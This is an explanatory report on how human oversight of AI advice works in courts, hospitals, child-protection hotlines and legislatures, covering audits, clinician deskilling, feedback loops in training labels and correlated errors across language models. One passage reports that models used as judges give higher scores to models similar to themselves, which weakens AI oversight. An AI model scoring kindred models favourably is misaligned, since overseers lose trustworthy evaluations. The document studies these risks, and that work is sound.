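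The court case shows that an easy check protects people only if someone has to do it. For example, a court could require lawyers to attach a copy of every decision they cite, which would make it hard to cite an invented one. Lawyers could still cite a real decision that the model had misinterpreted.

### Auditing a sample

An agency can learn how often a model fails by redoing a sample of its work. Suppose a police force uses a model to write 1,000 case summaries a month, and officers redo 100 of them from scratch. If 8 of the 100 contain a serious error, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. This takes a tenth of the labour of redoing everything. But about 72 of the other 900 summaries would also contain serious errors, and the force wouldn't know which ones.

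Relins and Birks would object that there is no agreed definition of a correct summary, and that findings about one version of a model may not apply to the next. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed suitable tests. During a pause, a force could still try a model on closed cases, where its errors could not affect an investigation. Officers could then debate the standard before anyone relied on the model.

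Courts could give agencies a reason to carry out such audits. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. He proposes that judges defer to an agency if it has audited its AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy against set standards. Each agency would record what a model is for, how it tested the model and which version it used. A large enough change to the model would require a new legal process.

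Caputo expects auditing to cost less than reviewing every decision in depth, because one audit can cover many decisions. An audit would also give judges something more useful to examine than an official's signature. Green's proposal is stricter, because the public would have to approve the agency's evidence before the tool affected anyone. An audit examined in court after a lawsuit may come too late for people the tool has already harmed. Neither proposal has field evidence like Allegheny County's.

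### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They call it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, and say this depends on the people involved, the technology and the organisation around them. The officer reviewing fraud flags therefore needs enough information, competence, authority and time.

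The officer needs information beyond what the software provides, such as the claimant's own account and the original records. Competence includes knowing how to judge a claim without the flag. An office could preserve this skill by having new officers decide some claims before they see the software's output.

An override button alone does not give a reviewer enough authority. If an officer needs a supervisor's approval to clear a flagged claim but not to stop a payment, stopping the payment is easier. Workers at the hotline similarly needed approval to drop a mandatory case but not to investigate it, which may be one reason they let so many mistaken labels stand. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

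Lack of time can defeat the other three. An officer with 60 flagged claims and seven and a half hours has 7.5 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the officer can read 22 files and must decide the other 38 claims without a proper reading. The office would have to hire more officers, flag fewer claims or accept that most of its reviews are nominal.

Even an officer with all four sees only one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend further layers of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many outputs and compliance staff enforce the rules. Allegheny County's experience supports this. The call workers there apparently corrected individual cases without finding the fault behind them, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Someone comparing the workers'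 decisions across hundreds of reports could have noticed that they kept investigating families with low scores, and asked why the scores were so low.

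## What happens when advice changes the experts and records that should correct it?

People who rely on a model can lose the means to correct it. Call workers at the Allegheny County hotline overruled many wrong scores, probably because they had heard the calls and learned the job before the tool arrived. When professionals take a model's advice every day, their records, skills and judgement may come to reflect that advice. Researchers have observed several steps of this process, but none of the studies below followed all of it, from a model's advice to a worse successor model.

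### Accepted advice becomes training data

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that it burns when she urinates, and the model suggests a urinary infection. The doctor accepts this without ordering a test and enters the diagnosis in her record, but she has chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection that can cause the same symptom. A developer later trains a new model on thousands of such records, using each recorded diagnosis as a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The new model learns to repeat the mistake, and nobody can tell from the label that the diagnosis came from a model, because a doctor signed it.

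In the children's discharge trial, doctors approved documents that still contained 20 of the 44 model errors counted. If physicians had learned a mistaken fact from an earlier model, they could also carry it into a later model's training by preferring replies that repeat it.

A simple calculation shows how much copied labels can slow correction. Suppose the current model is wrong at a rate e. A share a of the new labels copies its output, and independent experts, who are wrong at a rate h, supply the rest. If the new model is wrong as often as its labels, its error rate is:

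ae + (1 − a)h

With e at 10%, h at 2% and a at 0.9, the error rate falls only to 9.2%, whereas it would fall to 2% with no copying. If the developer retrains the model n times, with new labels each time, the error rate becomes h + aⁿ(e − h).

| Share of labels copied (a) | Experts' error (h) | Model's error after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
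| 0.9 | 2% | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 10.2% | 11.3% |

As long as experts supply some of the labels themselves, the model's error rate (e) moves towards the experts' own error rate (h). Labels copied from the model only slow this change, so h matters most in the long run. If relying on the model makes experts worse, h rises, and once h is higher than e, each round of training makes the model worse.

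The calculation assumes that copied labels are wrong as often as the model's output in general, but review can make them more accurate. If doctors corrected 55% of the wrong outputs and left the right ones alone, only about 4.8% of the outputs they accepted would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the other labels are independent, which may not be true if the experts have seen the model's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively.

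Copied labels also distort tests. Suppose a hospital tests a model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, using records in which 90% of the labels copy the model's output. The model would agree with all the copied labels and disagree with about 11.6% of the independent ones, which is more than 10% because some of those labels are wrong. Its measured error rate would be about 1.2%, so the hospital would have little reason to look for the other errors.

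### Decisions that hide the outcome

Sometimes following the advice prevents anyone from finding out that it was wrong. Suppose the model reads the histories of 1,000 patients and recommends a chlamydia test for 200 of them. The tests find 20 infections. Eight of the 800 untested patients are also infected, but the records don't include those infections. The model therefore appears to have found every case, although it found only 20 of 28, or 71%.

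If a developer then treats the untested patients as healthy, the next model learns from eight wrong labels that people like them don't need a test. Leaving untested patients out of the training data avoids those wrong labels, but then the model learns nothing about the people the previous model missed. Some of the eight will return with worse symptoms and get a correct diagnosis, but unless someone links it to the earlier visit, the record will show a new illness instead of a missed one.

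Unnecessary treatment can hide errors too. If a patient takes an antibiotic they don't need and gets better, the advice seems right because the doctor can't see that the patient would have recovered anyway. Detaining a defendant before trial similarly hides what the defendant would have done if released.

### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible polyps (growths in the bowel) on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on.

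The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

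The before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers did not measure, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

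The examinations with AI also raise doubts, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than before the tool arrived, though not significantly. If the doctors had lost skill but the patients were similar, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss. The lower rate may mean the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that doctors became less watchful even with the tool on. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for preventing cancer, was almost the same in both periods.

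If the fall was real, it may reflect lower effort more than lost ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had grown used to the tool became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI to detect polyps. A doctor waiting for the tool to mark a polyp may search less thoroughly, and the habit could persist when the tool is off.

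A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after doctors stop using such a tool altogether. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

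| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's rate after the tool's removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. But the result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

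In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to calling the change deskilling. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can focus on others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

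People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", and uses "mis-skilling" for learning a distorted version of a skill from faulty advice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and then a quiz on what they had learned. Those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The group prompted to use AI did particularly badly at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to review an AI's work.

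The evidence on trainee doctors is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A tool that marks a polyp may also teach a trainee what to look for, whereas an assistant that writes the code leaves the engineer less to work out.

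### People absorb the model's bias

Experts can keep their skills and still come to share a model's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed how this can happen when a small bias starts in people, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

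New participants then judged groups of faces without the network and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they answered for each group, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, also became more biased, with the share of "more sad" rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. The network also had less influence when the researchers described it as a person.

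The network exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent, with only 63% correct. When a picture gives little help in predicting a label, a network makes fewer mistakes by choosing the more common label more often. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on other labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the network's bias was 3 percentage points. When the labels were random but leaned towards "more sad" by the same amount, it chose "more sad" every time.

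This result shows a weakness in the earlier calculation, which assumed that a model is only as wrong as its labels. The network trained on participants' answers was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the participants, but its bias was about 15 percentage points, five times theirs. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the larger bias.

Judging faces in half a second is very different from practising medicine, where doctors have more time and can sometimes learn what happened to the patient. Glickman and Sharot also found that accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the danger comes from learning from a biased model.

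Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task closer to diagnosis. Participants classified simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The advice they received was right for 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong for one mixture. A doctor could easily consider such an adviser reliable, because its mistakes occur only in one kind of case.

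### When patients' outcomes contradicted the AI

Seeing outcomes should protect doctors from this kind of error, but two experiments with 223 physicians suggest that it may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes these experiments, which used a fictitious disease and opened the discussion of epistemic loops.

Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly responsive to a new drug and 30 as poorly responsive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

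| Experiment | Patients' label | Share treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | Highly responsive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug worked | Poorly responsive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug did nothing | Highly responsive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug did nothing | Poorly responsive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 patients labelled highly responsive and saw about 19 of them recover, but treated only about 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rates were the same, but a physician who remembered successes instead of calculating rates would have thought the label was accurate. The physicians also left only about three of the highly responsive patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment.

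Hidden outcomes cannot fully explain the second experiment. On average, physicians left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and saw about 18 of those 25 recover, which should have made them doubt the drug. Yet they rated it moderately effective even for patients labelled poorly responsive.

The physicians had no other information about the patients, the disease or how well the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that some may have deferred to it sensibly, as doctors do with established protocols. The sample came from an online research platform, and participants self-reported that they were doctors. The experiments also do not show that AI labels are especially persuasive, because the researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public that did not present the classification as AI-based. A mistaken label from a human authority might therefore mislead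 doctors just as much. In the first experiment, physicians with a more favourable attitude to AI were not significantly more likely to follow its labels, so choosing sceptical reviewers may not help.

### Keeping some judgement independent

One remedy is blind double reading, in which two experts judge the same case without seeing the model's output or each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. If each expert is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 4% of cases and agree on a wrong answer in about one in 2,500. At ten minutes per reading, double reading 1,000 cases takes about 333 hours of expert time, while double reading a random sample of 50 takes about 17. If both experts have absorbed the model's bias, they may make the same mistake. A hospital could reduce this risk by choosing one reader who does not use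 the model, or by comparing the answers with laboratory results.

A hospital can also withhold the model's advice at random, as the Polish centres did by date. No advice about those patients can then influence their records, and the hospital can see how well doctors do without it. But patients can miss out on good advice. If a tool raised the detection of a disease from 30% to 35% of patients, withholding it from 500 people would mean about 25 fewer detections. The Polish researchers considered withholding AI ethical because colonoscopy with and without it were both routine care.

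Comparing doctors' performance with and without an AI tool can mislead if they have already become dependent on it. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although doctors had found more before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit for the same reason. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. A hospital should therefore measure its doctors' performance before it introduces the tool.

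To reveal hidden outcomes, a hospital has to test some patients whom the model would leave untested. In the chlamydia example, testing a random 80 of the 800 would raise the number of tests by 40% and find, on average, fewer than one of the eight missed infections, with a 43% chance of finding none. Over twelve such months, the hospital would do 960 extra tests and find about ten missed infections, enough to show that the model was overlooking people.

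Marking labels by origin takes fewer resources. The record would show whether a diagnosis came from the model, a doctor who had not seen the model's answer, or a doctor who had. If 10,000 of 100,000 labels were independent, a developer could train on those alone and, in the earlier calculation, reach an error rate of 2% instead of 9.2%. But 10,000 labels may be too few for rare diseases, and if doctors work without the model mainly on simple cases, the labels will not represent difficult cases. Doctors would also have to record an opinion before seeing the advice, which takes time. Text that both a doctor and a model have edited is hard to classify.

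Practice without AI is meant to preserve doctors' skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the tool off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Simulation avoids the risk to patients but takes doctors away from their work. Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo there is no established solution to deskilling. Practice also won't correct a false belief if the doctor never learns the right answer, so the sessions need cases with known outcomes. In the interview with DHInsights, Viñas recommended training in critical thinking, which has reduced people's tendency to see effects that aren't there.

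Some doctors doubt that every old skill is worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. His example is reassuring about skills that a tool has made unnecessary, but a doctor who reviews a model's diagnoses still needs to be able to diagnose for as long as the hospital relies on that doctor to catch the model's mistakes.

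## Can deliberation and voting correct a faulty adviser?

Deliberation and voting can correct mistakes that affect a few legislators at a time, but they protect an assembly much less when many members get the same mistake from one model, or from several models that tend to be wrong together. An assembly still has an advantage over a lone doctor or hotline worker, because hundreds of people examine the advice, debate it in public and then vote.

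### Špecián's proposal

In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Špecián (2024) imagines an elected assembly of several hundred members facing a complex problem, such as drafting a new regulation. The members consult experts, debate, and then hold a majority vote. He proposes that language models could replace the experts, while only people would debate and vote.

Suppose the assembly is considering a bill to let pharmacists treat uncomplicated urinary infections without a doctor's prescription. Human experts on the subject are scarce, and they usually testify to the whole assembly at once. Many know only one discipline or struggle to explain it to outsiders, and some are under pressure from interest groups or colleagues. A model could answer each member privately and immediately. One member might ask how many emergency visits the bill would prevent, another how it would affect antibiotic resistance,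 and a third what it would mean for a district with only two pharmacies.

Špecián accepts that a model may hallucinate, but he worries more about value imposition, in which a model's builder passes its value judgements to an assembly that did not choose them. An adviser must decide what to mention and stress. A model might give more weight to future patients, who would face resistant bacteria, than to people in pain this week, and so recommend rejecting the bill. Every fact in the advice could be correct, and the members might not notice that it depended on a political choice they had not made.

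Špecián argues that democracies already have defences against such advice, because human experts also make things up and promote their own values. In a debate, members have to justify their claims. An opponent can ask to see the study a colleague has cited, or ask whose interests the recommendation puts first. Špecián expects most of the errors that debate doesn't catch to be random and specific to one member, so they cancel out in the vote. He also thinks private consultation would make members more independent of one another than shared hearings do.

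### Why voting can cancel errors

The claim that errors cancel out rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Epistemic democrats, who value democratic procedures partly because they tend to reach correct decisions, often appeal to it. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and all vote independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty (summarised in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*).

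Let p be the probability that a member is right, and set it at 0.6. A majority of three members is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 11 members, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. With 501 members, it is wrong only about three times in a million. On average, 301 of the 501 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 11 votes. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 251 vote correctly, which is more than four standard deviations below the average.

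The same arithmetic works against an assembly whose members are wrong more often than right. If p is 0.45, perhaps because most members share a popular misconception about antibiotics, the majority in a 501-member assembly is right only about 1% of the time.

### When members follow the same adviser

The theorem's result depends heavily on independence. Suppose a share s of the members adopt the same model's answer, and the model is wrong. The others still vote independently and are right with probability p. The expected share of correct votes is then (1 − s)p, and it falls below one half when:

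s > 1 − 1/(2p)

When p is 0.6, the limit is one-sixth. If 84 of the 501 members follow the mistaken adviser, the majority is expected to be wrong, even though the other 417 are as competent as before.

A good adviser can lead a weak assembly to the right decision in the same way. If p is 0.45 and the model is right, the expected share of correct votes is s + (1 − s) × 0.45, which exceeds one half when s is greater than one-eleventh, or about 46 members.

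| Members who follow the adviser | Chance of a correct majority: others right 60% of the time, adviser wrong | Chance of a correct majority: others right 45% of the time, adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 50 | 97% | 59% |
| 75 | 69% | 94% |
| 100 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 125 | 0.4% | over 99.99% |

When 125 members, a quarter of the assembly, follow the adviser, the majority almost always votes the adviser's way, whether the adviser is right or wrong. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, both assemblies will be right about 90% of the time. That is a large improvement for the weak assembly, but the competent one does worse because it would hardly ever have been wrong without the adviser.

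Members of the competent assembly would still have a good reason to follow the model, because each of them would be right 90% of the time instead of 60%. But if a quarter of them follow it, the assembly loses the accuracy it gained from having many independent voters. A rule that each member should rely on the best available source can therefore make their collective decision worse.

One-sixth is not a high threshold. Even when the model gave little or no explanation, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial agreed with its wrong diagnoses at least a quarter of the time, though some might have made the same mistake unaided. Legislators would probably know less about an unfamiliar subject than radiologists know about scans.

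Špecián's prediction that the surviving errors will be mostly random therefore matters a great deal, and I think there is reason to doubt it.

Members catch errors most easily in debate when they have received different answers. If one member's model invents a study, colleagues whose models never mentioned it will ask where it came from. If every member has received the same outdated figure for antibiotic resistance, the figure may go unchallenged because nobody hears a conflicting one. The errors that survive debate are therefore likely to be shared, and voting cannot cancel out shared errors.

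Real legislators were never fully independent. They belong to parties, read the same newspapers and hear the same lobbyists. Private conversations with a model might loosen some of these ties, as Špecián hopes, particularly for members who now depend on party briefings. Whether legislators become more independent overall depends on how much the model's answers vary between members, and on whether that variation reflects what members know or only how they phrase their questions.

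### Would several models be safer?

Špecián's first remedy for hallucination is to put the same question to several independently built models. He expects accurate answers to overlap and false ones to differ. This should work well against fabrications. The model Kalai and colleagues tested gave three different wrong birthdays in three attempts, and several models are unlikely to make up the same study. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models could have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

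*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one set of results, from 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

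The researchers also simulated employers who used models to screen job applicants, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not be entirely due to error, but applying to 20 employers gave people far fewer than 20 independent chances.

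Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too. In the same study, models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

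A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an effective number of advisers. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they count as:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 when one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when the models are always wrong on the same questions. It differs from the 60% agreement rate, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

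Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

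Sorting sentences is very different from advising on a bill, and several of those models are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. At those levels, five models would count as about two independent ones.

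Chen also notes that the average correlation can hide the most dangerous case, in which every model is wrong at once and no vote among them can produce the right answer. For example, three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, could all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In a larger pool of 67 models that Chen tested on one set of mathematics problems, all failed on the same 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate that the correlations predicted. That estimate comes from only 17 such problems. In general, combining models rarely beat the best single one.

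An assembly might try to reduce the overlap by choosing models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They worked out how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share e of the false claims, the rate is:

e² + ρe(1 − e)

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims (e) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas halving e to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. Choosing more accurate models would therefore help more than choosing models from different makers. The measured results fit this. In one analysis, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims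 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, shared acceptance rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A legislator asks each model whether the bill would reduce emergency visits and then, separately, whether it would fail to reduce them. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and if two models do this, they share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, answering yes to the false claim and no to the true one. But it takes only a few seconds, and legislators could easily learn it.

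### How people respond when models agree

Agreement between models can also make people more willing to give up a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Overall, the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, but the rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. In an assembly where p was 0.6, losing a tenth of the correct votes would lower p to 0.54, and the majority would still be right about 96% of the time. If the assembly lost more than a sixth of its correct votes, the majority would be more likely to be wrong than right.

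*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied the number of AI advisers while people predicted incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of dates. Small panels improved accuracy more than a single adviser did, but larger panels brought no further benefit. People relied too much on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting adviser eased the pressure to conform. An assembly that consults several models should therefore show members every answer, including dissenting ones, instead of a merged summary.

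### Debate and dissent

A model can mislead by leaving out facts that favour one side, even if everything it states is true. Comparing several models' answers may not reveal the omission, so Špecián also suggests having models debate. One would argue for the pharmacists' bill and the other against it, each attacking the other's claims, and the legislators would judge. If the first model mentioned only the emergency visits saved, the second would have a reason to bring up antibiotic resistance. The legislators would then only need to recognise that the missing fact was important, without having to find it themselves.

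In a debate, a model can expose a mistake only if it has the knowledge to recognise it, so two models that learned the same outdated figure may argue at length without questioning it. Debate also depends on the legislators' ability to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

Špecián considers debate too narrow because it mainly tests accuracy. He prefers a proposal from Zeynep Pamuk, the political theorist who argued that citizens need justifications they can follow. She wants expert bodies to publish dissenting opinions beside their recommendations, so that lay decision-makers can see the assumptions, the uncertainty and how far the experts agree. Models could write such dissents too. For the pharmacists' bill, a dissent might use the same figures as the main advice but give more weight to patients who live far from a doctor.

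When an expert on a committee disagrees with colleagues, the disagreement suggests that the evidence is contested. Dissent from a model that was told to dissent is less informative, because the model will comply even when the evidence is overwhelming. Its argument can reveal a hidden assumption, but an assembly can't infer how much experts agree from the fact that the model dissented. The assembly could partly solve this by asking several models for their own recommendations before requesting counterarguments.

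Špecián also wants to use public manuals to train legislators to write better questions and assess the answers critically. In the Lahore trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still gave worse diagnoses when the advice was faulty, which suggests that training legislators would not be enough. Legislators would also have to assess advice on farming one week and banking the next. His other proposals include training models specially for assemblies, under rules that the public has approved.

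### What groups do with AI advice

Nobody has tested Špecián's full proposal in a legislature, and he calls for experiments in simulated assemblies. The closest evidence comes from small groups. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction from COMPAS, software that scores defendants for American judges. Ninety-three people decided alone, and 92 groups, which started with three members each, discussed every case in a chatroom until they agreed.

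Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so groups had little to gain by deferring to it. In the chat logs, some people used its prediction as a starting point for their own, and some groups used it to break a tie, which may explain how it gained influence. An adviser used to break ties could have great influence in a closely divided assembly, even if most members ignore it.

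Discussion had some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned wrong predictions, and their decisions were fairer by one measure, because their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members had different ways of judging cases relied on COMPAS less, but this did not make them more accurate.

The same researchers then tested an AI devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Members of 120 groups made their own predictions, saw an AI system's prediction, discussed the case and then voted. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the discussion to challenge either the AI system's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout.

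Only the version that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. Because the interval barely excludes zero and this was one of four versions tested, the result could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy.

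The devil's advocate also helped least with the cases where the groups most needed it, and the improvement came mainly from other cases. The hardest cases involved Black defendants with few previous offences. The researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of the predicting system's training data, and the system was right on only 37.5% of their cases in the experiment. Groups with the most effective devil's advocate were the most accurate but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so legislators who judged such a tool by how the debate felt might well get rid of it.

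These participants were strangers working for small payments, and they had no constituents or parties. They talked in groups of three until they agreed, which tests discussion more than large-scale voting. Professional teams may do better. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to an algorithm's success there, but it could not compare teams directly with individuals.

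Another approach is to collect people's judgements before the model can influence them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy compared with giving people the AI's advice. An assembly would not want to count a model's vote, but it could hold a non-binding vote before members consult one. If support for the pharmacists' bill fell from 300 members to 240 after the consultation, the debate could focus on what had persuaded 60 members to change their minds and whether it was true.

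### Keeping models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making. They examine projects that use models to summarise public comments, combine people's opinions into a joint statement, stand in for individual voters or moderate discussions. They argue mainly that democracy has to let people with conflicting interests live together, which requires losers to accept defeat. A majority vote helps because everyone can see how it works and check the count. If a model produces the outcome, the losing side cannot inspect the procedure or rule out manipulation.

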